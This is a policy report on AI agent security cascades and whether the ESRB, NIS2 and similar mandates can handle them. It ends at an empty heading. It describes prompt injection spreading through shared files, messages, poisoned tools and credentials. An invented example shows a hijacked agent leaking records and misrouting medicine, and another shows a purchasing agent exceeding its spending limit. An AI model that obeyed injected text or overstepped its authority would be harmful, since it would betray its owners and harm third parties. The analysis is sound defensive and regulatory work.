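# Systemic cyber risk mandates and security failures that spread between AI agents

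## What a security cascade among AI agents is, and what a mandate has to settle

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, accounts or messages with little step-by-step direction from a person. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some of what these agents read now comes from other agents. An attacker who gains control of one agent may therefore gain control of others. A security cascade is a security failure in one agent that causes failures in other agents, which cause further ones. Laws in Europe and the United States already give public bodies tasks that deal with security failures spreading between organisations, but lawmakers did not have AI agents in mind when they set those tasks.

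In an invented example of a cascade, a freight company runs an agent that reads the documents its customers send in. One document contains a passage written for any AI system that reads it. The agent treats the passage as an instruction and adds it as a delivery rule to a planning file that the company shares with a medicines wholesaler. The wholesaler's agent reads that file every morning. It follows the rule, sends customer records to an outside address, routes several deliveries to the wrong depots, and repeats the rule in its messages to the ordering agents of the hospitals it supplies. Two hospitals run short of a drug. Nobody at the wholesaler has seen the original document, and the attacker has never had any contact with the wholesaler.

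The passage in the document is a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction. A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions while keeping the access its owner gave it, and that access explains most of the damage. The wholesaler's agent didn't need a stolen password to reach the customer records, because the wholesaler had already given it access to them.

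*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so a company cannot assume that its choice of model has removed the problem. The models did differ sharply in how many attacks worked, and a contest with so many attempts is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would hijack an ordinary agent.

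### How a compromise gets from one agent to another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "link" to mean any channel through which one agent affects another. Four kinds matter most here.

Messages are the most obvious way for an attack to spread between agents. One agent asks another to do something that serves the attacker's aim. Filtering messages for suspicious text helps only up to a point, since an agent may rephrase a malicious instruction as a legitimate task for the next one. As *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, checking each agent separately may then fail to stop the spread.

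An attack spreads more slowly through shared memory and shared files, such as the planning file in the freight case, but it is harder to clean up. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) cites work in which malicious content in a shared store influenced agents that had no direct exposure to the attacker. Restarting a hijacked agent does little if it then reads the same file again. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that undoing a compromise becomes much harder once memory and the structure of the network are involved.

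A tool is an outside service that an agent calls, such as a search engine or a payment system. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular job. A malicious tool or skill can hide instructions in its description, or change its behaviour after the agent's owner has approved it. Many agents get tools from the same public collections, so a malicious tool can reach companies that have no dealings with each other.

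The remaining route is credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys that agents hold, and poisoned skills commonly target them. An attacker with a working key does not need to persuade the next agent of anything. Delegated authority has a similar effect, because if an attacker takes over a coordinating agent, the agents below it may carry out its orders as if the owner had given them.

Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms, including insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. Agents that work for different people in a firm interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. Customer-facing agents mostly have narrow tasks and strict limits. This suggests that the shared file in the freight case is realistic, but the onward chain to the hospitals' ordering agents goes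 somewhat beyond what companies do today. The researchers warn, however, that a company can join a network of agents without noticing, when a customer or supplier starts using an agent at the other end of a service designed for people.

### Contagion, common exposure and failures with no attacker

Ten companies could lose control of their agents on the same afternoon through either contagion or common exposure. In contagion, an earlier failure causes each later one, as when the freight company's agent passes the false rule to the wholesaler's. In common exposure, many agents fail at once because they share a weakness, and no victim infects another. The attacker might have sent the same document to ten companies whose agents all run on one model. If the ten companies had no connection with one another, contagion would have ended at the first, while common exposure would still have hit all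 ten.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models saw 108 market snapshots, three times each, and chose whether to buy, sell or hold a position of 300 shares. Some snapshots included a fake, unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Two of the models sold every time they saw the report, and the third sold in 77% of cases. They nearly always sold the whole position. The agents did not communicate with one another, so these sales came from common exposure. DeepSeek's model also sold in 89% of cases when there was no report but the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. That makes contagion possible, because one agent's sale lowers the price that the next agent reads. The fake report contained no instructions, and the agents were doing the job their owners had set them, on false information.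 Many agents can therefore fail at once without anyone hijacking them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, explain why in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Contagion depends mainly on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. An outbreak stays small if this number is below one, but can reach a large share of the linked agents if it is above one. Cutting links between agents lowers the number, as does running them on different models so that an attack on one fails on the next.

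For common exposure the arithmetic is less forgiving. Nagaraj and Lee write the harm to each agent as the sum of a shared shock and a private one. Suppose the shared shock strikes with probability *p* and costs each agent an amount *M*. Let μ be the average private harm, and consider the worst 1 − τ share of outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in those worst outcomes tends to

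M·p / (1 − τ) + μ

whereas the ordinary expected harm is only M·p + μ. (The formula holds when *p* is no larger than 1 − τ.) Take a flaw in a shared model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of striking and a cost of 100 per agent, and ignore the private harm. The expected loss is 1 per agent. In the worst 5% of outcomes the average loss is 20, and it stays at 20 whether there are a thousand agents or a million. Had each agent faced its own separate one-in-a-hundred chance, a large population would have lost close to 1 per agent in nearly every outcome. Cutting the links between agents does nothing to the figure of 20. It falls only if the flaw becomes rarer or less harmful, or if fewer agents depend on the shared model.

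This result about structure follows from the assumption that a shared shock exists. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative and that fitting the model to real deployments remains an open problem. The assumption has some support. When CAISI and its partners tried the contest's attacks on other models, certain families of "universal" attacks often worked across models and tasks, and those that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. So two companies that buy from different suppliers may still share a weakness. Nagaraj and Lee add that if agents copy each other more under stress, a population in which every agent runs a different model can still face a common risk.

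A single attack can involve both common exposure and contagion. When fifty companies download the same poisoned tool, they have a common exposure. It becomes contagion when their agents pass the tool's instructions on to business partners. Deliberate attacks also differ from random failures, such as a bad software update, because the attacker chooses the time and the target, and a model that everybody uses is an attractive target.

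Agents can also exceed their limits without an outside attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Partway through a negotiation that takes several days, the owner realises this limit was a mistake and cuts it to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Such errors can spread, because the next agent may accept a wrong output as valid input. The owner has to repair the permissions, make the agent confirm its authority before it commits, or require a person to approve larger decisions, since there is no intruder to remove or malicious text to filter out.

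In the first hours of an incident these failures can be hard to tell apart, because in each case an investigator sees agents doing harmful things with access they legitimately hold. Isolating the agents is the right response to contagion. If the cause is a flaw in a shared model, isolation limits the damage but leaves the flaw everywhere else. If one owner has set one limit wrongly, isolation may be a harmful mistake. Isolation has drawbacks even when it is right. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that defences which reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also impair the agents' collaboration.

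### Four things a mandate settles

A mandate is the legal task of a public body. Whether it reaches a cascade among agents depends on four things.

The protected interest is what the mandate exists to safeguard, such as financial stability or the continuity of essential services, and it determines which harms count. In the freight case, the harms are a leak of customer records and a shortage of medicine in two hospitals. A body charged with financial stability would have little reason to act unless the cascade spread to banks or payment systems. A cascade that cost ten thousand small firms a modest sum each might not harm any protected interest.

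The mandate's perimeter is the set of organisations it applies to, and a cascade can pass in and out of it. The freight company, the wholesaler, the hospitals, the host of the shared file and the developer of the underlying model are different kinds of organisation, and a law may well cover only some of them. If the first victim is outside the perimeter, the authority will learn of the attack from the second, which knows only that a trusted file contained a bad rule.

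A mandate also has to settle what triggers it. Some tasks, such as monitoring risks, run all the time. Others begin when an incident passes a threshold of seriousness, which is hard to apply to cascades. Reid and colleagues observe that each organisation in a cascade sees what looks like a small local anomaly, such as an odd request or an unexpected call to an outside service. If every organisation measures only its own losses, none may reach the threshold, however large the total. The wording of the trigger also decides whether a failure with no attacker counts.

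Powers are what the body may do once the mandate applies, which could include collecting information, publishing warnings, ordering changes, imposing fines or halting a service. Stopping contagion requires the power to have connections cut quickly across several companies at once. Reducing common exposure requires acting long beforehand to address how many organisations rely on one supplier. If an agent exceeds its limits, the power to make its owner correct them may be enough. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a cascade that runs through shared infrastructure, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption if it tried.

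A mandate must pass on all four counts to cover a cascade, and which one it fails affects how legislators can fix it. They can widen a perimeter or add a reporting duty without changing a law's purpose. But if the mandate protects a different interest from the one a cascade threatens, they have to give a body a new purpose, which strengthens the case for a separate mandate.

Three existing mandates are the natural candidates. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the stability of the EU financial system as a whole and has examined how a cyber incident could grow into a financial crisis. It can issue warnings and recommendations, but not binding orders.

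NIS2, formally Directive (EU) 2022/2555, is the EU's cybersecurity law for organisations it classes as essential or important, in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It requires them to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. National authorities supervise them and can impose fines.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the federal effort to protect critical infrastructure and keeps a list of National Critical Functions, whose disruption would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. It works largely through advice, warnings and voluntary cooperation with the companies that run the infrastructure.

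If these mandates in their current form do not cover a cascade like the one that began with a freight document, legislators could extend one or more of them or create a separate mandate for cascades among agents.

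## How the European Systemic Risk Board explains a cyber incident that becomes a crisis

In May and June 2017 two malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, disabled computers at hospitals, banks and shipping companies in many countries. That October the ESRB set up a working group to examine whether a cyber incident could endanger the financial system as a whole. The ESRB published the group's conclusions in *Systemic cyber risk* (2020), and *The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020) describes the underlying model at greater length. Both documents predate today's AI agents, but they explain how a security failure in one organisation grows into a crisis for many, and the ESRB still builds on this work in its 2026 publications on AI.

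The ESRB treats cyber risk as a branch of operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems. Cyber risk differs from other operational risks because incidents can spread faster and more widely and may be deliberate. Malicious software can infect a network faster than people can intervene, and it can reach organisations in other sectors and countries that nobody targeted. Some attackers also want to cause as much disruption as they can.

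Cascades among agents have these features to varying degrees. In the freight example, the wholesaler's agent reads the shared planning file once a day, so the false rule would take days to reach the hospitals. A poisoned tool in a popular public collection could come much closer to WannaCry in scale. Intent is present when an attacker hijacks an agent, but not when an agent exceeds its limits by mistake. The ESRB's 2020 report concentrates on malicious incidents because they do the most to undermine confidence. It also covers accidents, as does the definition of a cyber incident it borrows from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

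### The four stages

The model divides an incident into context, shock, amplification and systemic event. Context means the circumstances in which the incident arises: who or what poses the threat, which weakness it exploits, what is at stake and which defences are in place. Ros writes the risk to a single organisation as

(threat × vulnerability × asset × consequence) / countermeasures

This expression shows which factors raise the risk and that defences lower it, but it is not meant for calculation. It treats threat and vulnerability as independent, which Ros concedes is a simplification, since attackers look for weak targets.

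An incident can start at one firm, at several firms independently at the same time, or at a supplier that the financial sector relies on. The model therefore allows for both contagion and common exposure.

The shock is the immediate damage where the incident starts. It has a technical side, in which information loses a property such as confidentiality, integrity (being accurate and complete) or availability, and a business side, such as lost revenue, broken contracts or a suspended service. Ros concludes from a set of scenarios that losing availability or integrity can lead to a systemic event, whereas losing another property on its own is unlikely to. The ESRB worries most about the destruction, encryption or alteration of data that represent value, such as account balances. By this standard, the wholesaler's leak of customer records would matter less than the false delivery rule, because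 the rule corrupts information that other organisations act on.

During amplification, the shock spreads and intensifies. Two thresholds determine whether it ends in a systemic event. The lower one is the level of disruption within which firms are supposed to operate. The upper one, the impact tolerance threshold, is the point at which disruption to key economic functions could seriously harm the wider economy. The gap between them is the system's capacity to absorb shocks. An incident may push several banks past the lower threshold without doing lasting harm if the system recovers before reaching the upper one. Authorities can widen the gap by demanding more of firms, which costs money.

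Ros says that measuring impact remains mainly a matter of judgement, so there is no numerical threshold at which an incident becomes systemic. Authorities would have to decide whether an incident is systemic while it is happening, with incomplete information from the affected firms.

An analyst can also skip the context stage and look only at the impact, treating a payment system outage the same way whether a worm, a faulty update or a hijacked agent caused it. This makes the model easy to apply to agents because the analyst doesn't have to identify the type of failure first, but the right remedy still depends on the cause.

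### What makes an incident grow

Ros describes fourteen amplifiers, conditions that make a shock spread further or do more damage. Ten can worsen any operational disruption, and four are specific to cyber incidents.

Homogeneity, the use of the same products everywhere, amplifies common exposure. Economies of scale leave the world with few kinds of IT system, so one flaw can expose many organisations to attack. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the weakness that WannaCry later exploited. Hackers published a tool for exploiting it in April, and the attack began on 12 May. Ros reports that it reached more than 300,000 computers at 30,000 firms in 150 countries, though the ESRB's report gives a lower figure of about 230,000 computers. The attack stopped because a researcher accidentally found a switch in the program that turned it off. Agents face a similar problem when they share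 models and tool collections.

Complexity makes it hard to see where a failure will spread next. Ros borrows here from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is little slack between their parts. People need time to work out what has happened in a complex system, and tight coupling takes that time away. Agents that rephrase what they receive make the investigation harder, because every copy of the malicious instruction may look different.

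An incident tends to get worse the longer it goes unnoticed. Ros cites a 2018 survey by IBM and the Ponemon Institute in which data breaches cost an average of $3.11 million when firms identified them within 100 days and $4.21 million when they took longer. Financial firms took 163 days on average to identify one. Capital One, a US bank, learned of a breach affecting nearly 106 million people only because somebody sent it an anonymous email, about four months after the first intrusion. Ros attributes some of these delays to attackers who work slowly, in steps too small to set off an alarm. In a cascade among agents, the steps may look small because they happen in different companies, even if the attacker makes no effort to hide them.

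Ros defines persistence as the determination of a human attacker who keeps adapting until an attack works. Mandiant, a US security firm, traced one group to 141 victims and found that it stayed inside their networks for an average of 356 days. A false rule in a file that agents read every morning can last just as long, even if the attacker loses interest. Ros's definition does not cover this case because it rests on intent.

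An attacker can also strike in several places at once, which Ros calls concurrency. One group broke into companies that manage IT systems for others, and through them reached targets in 15 jurisdictions. Pervasiveness means that cyber incidents tend to turn up everywhere, regardless of distance, until there are more than responders can handle. Ros also observes that small actors can now do disproportionate damage, intentionally or not.

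Speed of transmission matters because a failure can spread before even good decisions can stop it. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed faulty code that executed more than four million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. There was no attacker, and the software did what its code told it to do. Of the cases in Ros's paper, this one is closest to an agent that exceeds its limits. The market absorbed the failure through a fairly orderly rescue.

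A single amplifier is rarely enough to turn a cyber incident into a crisis. Ros compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep moving, so a shock gets through only when the holes line up. A systemic event would require both this alignment and a lack of effective countermeasures, a combination he considers conceivable but extreme.

### From failed computers to lost confidence

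The shock spreads through three channels. In the operational channel, one disruption causes another, as when a bank that cannot reconcile its accounts leaves other banks waiting for payments. Doubt spreads through the confidence channel, and losses spread through the financial channel, for example when a bank fails to repay its lenders or sells assets so fast that prices fall. A shock in any channel can spread within that channel or to the other two, so Ros arranges them in a grid of nine combinations.

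"Contagion" in this grid covers more than spread from one victim to the next. It includes an operational failure at a bank that makes the bank's own customers nervous, and a run on a bank that has had no incident but that its customers think resembles one that has. The second case is important for agents. If one bank's customer-service agent were found to have sent account details to a stranger, customers of other banks that use similar agents might lose trust in them, even though no malicious instruction had ever reached those banks.

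NotPetya shows how far an incident can go through the operational channel alone. The context was a tax-accounting program called M.E.doc, which had around 400,000 users across Ukraine. Attackers hid a backdoor into users' computers in the program's updates and combined it with known weaknesses in Windows. According to the ESRB, they were probably trying to disrupt many sectors of the country at once.

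In the NotPetya attack, the shock was the irreversible encryption or deletion of files. The malware looked like ransomware, but paying would not have brought the data back. The loss of availability and integrity was permanent, and the attack disrupted several banks, the central bank and the main stock markets in Ukraine.

Amplification took seconds in some networks. Ros, drawing on a magazine investigation, reports that NotPetya brought down the network of one large bank in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a major transit hub in 16 seconds. It moved through trusted connections, and companies with offices in Ukraine carried it into their networks elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The drug maker Merck lost $870 million and had to interrupt the manufacture of several medicines.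 Total damage exceeded $10 billion. The malicious update was a common exposure for everyone who installed it. The malware then spread by contagion within and between networks, reaching many victims that had no use for Ukrainian tax software.

Whether NotPetya reached the last stage depends on whether one looks at Ukraine or the world. In Ukraine, it hit more than 22 banks, four hospitals in Kyiv alone, six power companies, two airports and nearly every federal agency, and it wiped a tenth of the country's computers. Ros thinks it might be reasonable to call this a systemic event for Ukraine. It was not one globally, since no major financial institution or market outside the country suffered, but the ESRB believes it came close. Maersk recovered its data thanks to a single server that happened to be offline, and an attack on banks in a global financial centre would have had much larger consequences.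 The ESRB's view is plausible but can't be tested, and the Maersk example concerns the world economy more than the financial system that the ESRB oversees.

According to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), a cyber incident becomes a systemic crisis when the disruption of critical functions, or the actual or expected losses, grow too large for the financial system to absorb, and trust in the system erodes. Suppose two banks are unable to lend to each other because a payment system is down. They can find workarounds as long as each believes the other will eventually pay. If they expect large losses, they become unwilling to lend, and the workarounds fail. In its 2020 report, the ESRB treats this change from unable to unwilling as the tipping point.

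The ESRB's group wrote hypothetical scenarios to explore how a cyber incident might become a systemic crisis. In one, a supplier's faulty update corrupts the payment data of a large domestic bank. Technicians miss the deadline for updating balances, and millions of payments pile up. Cards and cash machines stop working. False rumours of a sophisticated attack spread on social media, and the bank can't refute them because it doesn't yet know the cause. Customers of other banks start withdrawing money, and foreign investors who can't tell one domestic bank from another charge all of them more to borrow. The cause turns out to be old code that the update accidentally reactivated.

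Ros finds that accidents are much less likely than attacks to create damaging uncertainty, because people understand their causes sooner. This scenario doesn't quite fit that finding. The accident at the imaginary bank becomes dangerous because the explanation arrives late. Failures among agents may often be similar, since investigators can struggle at first to tell a hijacking from an error, and the bank would have nothing reassuring to tell the public in the meantime.

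In another scenario, attackers spend months inside a bank's systems, sabotage the backups and then wipe the account balances. In the third, they falsify prices and trading positions, so some traders withdraw and automatic orders sell into a falling market. The ESRB judged that false prices could paralyse markets for several days but were unlikely to cause anything like a full financial crisis. The mechanism is similar to that in the trading experiment where language models sold nearly everything because of an unsourced report, so this scenario would presumably be worse if more automated traders reacted alike.

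The ESRB is less concerned about theft than about lasting damage to account data, which could start a panic. It finds it hard to imagine fraudulent transfers large enough to threaten financial stability. In the ESRB's terms, a single hijacked agent that can alter a large bank's account balances may therefore be more dangerous than thousands of agents that leak customer emails or pay false invoices.

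Ros says only that the current evidence suggests operational contagion alone is not enough to cause a crisis. By 2020 no cyber incident had had a systemic effect on the financial system, so the evidence consisted of past incidents that had stopped short of a crisis and hypothetical scenarios that the group had designed to show how one might come about. The group then drew its conclusions about confidence from scenarios in which it had given confidence a large role. The best support for the claim is that it agrees with the history of bank runs and credit crises. It is less obvious that it would hold outside finance. A hospital that runs out of a drug, for example, is in trouble however much it trusts its supplier.

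### What the ESRB may do

Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 gives the ESRB the task of macroprudential oversight, as opposed to the supervision of individual banks. The regulation defines systemic risk, in a definition the ESRB cited in 2020, as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". The ESRB's concern therefore includes harm to the wider economy, but only when it comes through the financial system.

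When the ESRB considers such a risk significant, it can issue a warning, which it may make public, and recommend remedies. It addresses warnings and recommendations to the EU, its member states and public authorities. Recipients of a recommendation must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing, while a warning creates no such duty. The ESRB cannot order a bank to disconnect its agents, and it has no authority over the companies that develop AI models.

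The ESRB's recommendations can nevertheless lead to new institutions. In December 2021 it recommended that the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets work with the European Central Bank, the ESRB itself and national authorities to develop a joint response to major cross-border cyber incidents that could have a systemic impact on the EU's financial sector. This led to the pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF), through which financial authorities exchange information and coordinate. If a malicious instruction spread among the agents of several large banks, this framework would be the natural place for supervisors to share information. But it covers only financial authorities, so the host of a shared file, the developer of a model and the regulators of a hospital or a freight company are not part of it.

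In January 2022 the ESRB went further with a report, *Mitigating systemic cyber risk*, that asked for macroprudential mandates to include cyber resilience. In 2023 and 2024 it worked on the tools that authorities would need, such as cyber stress tests. Ros had described these as tests in which firms show that they can stay within the impact thresholds during a severe but plausible incident. His list of possible tools also includes maps of the connections between firms and circuit breakers that stop an operational failure from spreading across the system. Both would help against cascades among agents, though a map of connections between banks would have to show which of their agents read which shared files and call which tools.

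Ros also suggested that when weaknesses arise from dependencies outside the financial sector, authorities may need to consider what this implies for a perimeter limited to that sector.

### The 2026 warning on frontier AI models

The ESRB's General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It did so because a new group of general-purpose AI models can find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them. The ESRB issued its formal warning in *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) and gave the analysis behind it in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

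To illustrate how quickly AI models are getting better at cyberattacks, the ESRB cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A person would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average. A few months later, the latest models could complete all of it on the same budget.

The main consequence is that banks have less time to test and install patches. Somebody who discovers a flaw in a product usually tells its maker and waits, often for 90 days, before making the flaw public. After that, experts used to need days or weeks to build an attack that worked against a particular organisation. Banks rely on these delays, but according to the ESRB, the new models can build attacks in minutes or hours.

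Patches can also help attackers. A patch changes the part of the program that contains the flaw, so a model can examine the patch, work out the flaw and attack everyone who has not yet installed it. If a bank needs longer to test a patch than an attacker needs to analyse it, the bank must either install it hastily and risk breaking a critical system, or test it properly and remain exposed in the meantime. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 as an example of what can go wrong in the software on which banks depend. That disruption at a widely used security supplier cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more. Banks also rank flaws by severity and assess each one separately, so many severe flaws at once could overwhelm the procedure.

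A flaw in ordinary software eventually gets a patch, but a bank whose AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection may have no patch to wait for, because no model in CAISI's contest withstood every injection.

The warning describes three asymmetries. The first is between jurisdictions, because the leading developers are in the United States and China and the EU cannot count on access to their newest models. The ESRB reported that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls. The second is between attackers and defenders. Attackers can use a new model immediately, but banks have to keep services running, follow rules on testing changes and wait for suppliers, some of whom maintain old systems not designed for security. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long run. The third is between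 rich and poor institutions, because licences and specialists cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one, and the weakest firm can put the others at risk.

Concentration is the other main theme. Banks depend on the same open-source components and on a few providers of AI models and cloud services, so a flaw in any of these could lead to many successful attacks at once. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB cautions that some institutions are exempt and that the register may miss suppliers further down the chain. It also seems likely to miss a free tool that a bank's agent picks up from a public collection.

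All of this treats AI as a tool for attackers or as a supplier on which too many banks depend. The July report mentions AI agents as tools for automating attacks, but a bank's own agents come up only in connection with visibility. Both publications note that financial institutions struggle to keep track of where they use AI, including in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and links with third parties. The July report adds that limited visibility could also hamper suppliers and authorities when they respond to an incident. This would make a cascade harder to stop, because nobody can isolate an agent they don't know about. Neither publication considers that one bank's agent might pass a malicious instruction to another's.

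None of the July report's three scenarios involves the hijacking of an agent that a bank itself deployed, or an accident among such agents, although the 2020 report had included an accident among its scenarios. In the mildest, criminals use the new models to rob small banks and crypto firms, and worried customers move their money to larger banks. In the next, foreign intelligence services gain a hidden, long-term presence in large banks and financial authorities. In the most severe, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading disinformation, then leaks the model so that criminals can join in. All three begin with human attackers who have a motive and choose their targets. The ESRB describes the scenarios as illustrative and not exhaustive, so the absence of agent failures is weak evidence that it considers them unimportant.

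The ESRB relies on others to act on its warning. It says supervisors should take the risks into account within their existing mandates, and the ECB has asked the large banks it supervises for action plans by 31 October 2026. The ESRB also calls for a response that involves AI providers, software makers and open-source maintainers, over whom financial supervisors have limited authority. The July report mentions the EU's AI Act as one possible way to address some of these concerns.

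The ESRB has promised to monitor how the use of these models affects the financial sector, reassess the risk every quarter and consider it in future scenarios. It could add a scenario in which a prompt injection spreads between banks through their own agents. It would not need a new legal mandate to do so, because the regulation defines systemic risk by its effects on the financial system.

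## How the NIS2 Directive deals with security failures that spread between organisations

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, places security duties on individual organisations such as hospitals, power companies, cloud providers and ministries, whereas the ESRB starts from the financial system as a whole and looks for what could break it. The directive aims for "a high common level of cybersecurity across the Union". If each organisation protects its own systems and reports its own serious incidents, fewer failures should start and fewer should spread. The directive has no equivalent of the ESRB's impact tolerance threshold, which measures how much disruption the whole system can bear.

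Requiring each organisation to manage its own security works better against contagion than against common exposure. A malicious instruction can spread only through poorly protected firms, so each firm that improves its defences removes a possible step. But if twenty hospitals compare suppliers carefully and all choose the same well-made scheduling agent, each has done what the law requires, and together they have created a common exposure. NIS2 also includes several provisions that address risks beyond the single organisation, and these matter most for cascades among agents.

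EU member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. They may set stricter rules than the directive requires, so an agent's owner can face different requirements in different countries.

### Who is inside the perimeter

An organisation falls under NIS2 if it belongs to a listed type and is large enough. Annex I lists eleven sectors of high criticality, among them energy, transport, banking, health, digital infrastructure and public administration. Annex II adds seven others, such as postal services, food, chemicals and some manufacturing. The annexes name types of entity within each sector, so a company that works in the sector but isn't one of those types is not covered.

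The size rule then excludes most small companies. An entity must be at least medium-sized under the EU's standard definition, which broadly means it has 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million.

NIS2 divides the entities it covers into two classes, essential and important. Essential entities are mainly Annex I organisations that are larger than medium-sized, meaning they have at least 250 staff, or more than €50 million in turnover and more than €43 million on the balance sheet. Central government bodies and a few others, such as top-level domain registries, are essential whatever their size. All other covered entities are important. Both classes have the same security and reporting duties, but authorities can supervise essential entities more closely and fine them more heavily. Banks are also covered, but DORA, the financial sector's own law, replaces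 NIS2's security and reporting duties for them.

NIS2 covers some small organisations despite its size rule. For instance, a member state can include the only provider of an essential service, or a provider whose disruption could significantly affect public health. Article 2(2)(d) adds any entity of a listed type if disruption of its service "could induce a significant systemic risk", particularly in sectors where the disruption could cross borders. This provision is the closest NIS2 comes to the ESRB's approach.

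This clause removes the size limit but still covers only the listed types of entity. A ten-person company that runs agents for half the clinics in a region could fall under it, because a company that installs and manages software for other businesses is a managed service provider, which is a listed type. A company of the same size that publishes a popular free tool for agents probably could not, because no listed type clearly fits it. The clause also depends on disruption of the entity's service, but a hijacked agent may keep providing its service while it passes false instructions to others. NIS2 doesn't define "systemic risk", so member states can reach different decisions about similar companies.

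In the freight example, NIS2 has gaps in coverage at the start of the chain. A freight company that carries goods by road is probably outside its scope, since the road entries in Annex I cover traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, not hauliers. Annex I does not list medicines wholesalers either, though a member state may have designated the one in the example as a critical entity under a sister directive, which would bring it into scope. The hospitals are covered as healthcare providers if they meet the size rule, and so is the host of the shared file if it is a cloud provider. Neither annex lists developers of AI models. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud computing provider, which the directive defines by remote access to a shared pool of computing resources, but this is open to dispute.

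### How the provisions treat spread

Article 21 requires each entity to manage risks to its own systems and to limit the impact of incidents on its customers and on other services. It lists ten minimum measures, including supply chain security. An entity has to consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, the quality of the supplier's products and how securely the supplier develops them.

This provision covers only failures that spread directly from a supplier to its customer. Under such a rule, companies that used M.E.doc, the Ukrainian tax program through which NotPetya first spread, would have had to examine its maker. A company that caught the malware through a business partner's network would have had no reason to look at M.E.doc. In the freight example, the hospitals must consider the wholesaler but not the freight company behind it. It is unclear whether someone who puts a free tool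 in a public collection is a "supplier" to the owner of an agent that picks it up. Two other measures on the list, secure acquisition of systems and access control, may help more here. If a hospital lets its ordering agent read delivery rules but requires a person's approval before the agent acts on large changes, it limits the damage from a bad rule, wherever the rule came from.

Article 22 allows the EU to assess the security of a critical product or service that many organisations depend on, instead of leaving each customer to judge it alone.

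Article 23 deals with contagion again, this time by having victims raise the alarm. An entity must report a significant incident to its national incident response team or competent authority in stages:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an early warning that indicates any suspicion of a malicious cause or cross-border effects;
- within 72 hours, a first assessment of severity and impact, with any available traces that could help others detect the same attack;
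- within a month of that assessment, a final report that includes the likely root cause.

The body that receives an early warning should reply within 24 hours where possible, and must inform other affected member states where appropriate. The entity that reported the incident must, where appropriate, warn customers whose service is likely to be affected. If a significant threat could reach its customers, it must tell them how they can protect themselves. This duty could lead an essential or important entity to warn the next organisation in a chain before the next agent reads the file.

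An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the entity itself, or considerable damage to others. A company whose own losses are trivial must therefore report if it knows that its hijacked agent is sending false orders to hospitals. This assumes that hijacking an agent counts as an "incident", which the directive defines as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services.

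Article 29 lets organisations voluntarily exchange information about threats, partly to limit their spread. Suppliers and organisations outside the directive's scope can take part, so the freight company could join even though it has no duty to report. Article 30 also lets organisations outside the scope report to the authorities voluntarily. Sharing information also helps with common exposure, because the first company to find a malicious tool can warn others that have installed it. Sharing works less well when agents rephrase the instructions they pass on.

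The provisions on crises apply to either kind of spread, because NIS2's definition of a large-scale cybersecurity incident does not depend on how the failure travelled. An incident qualifies if it exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. The second condition is fairly easy to meet, since one false delivery rule could affect hospitals on both sides of a border.

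Each member state must have a crisis authority and a response plan for such incidents. Article 16 brings the crisis authorities together in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. Its members build a shared picture of the situation, assess the consequences, propose measures and support political leaders' decisions. EU-CyCLONe covers all the listed sectors, so it could connect health and transport authorities, which the financial authorities' EU-SCICF can't do. Like EU-SCICF, it coordinates but can't order a company to disconnect anything, a power that belongs to national authorities.

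### What national authorities can order

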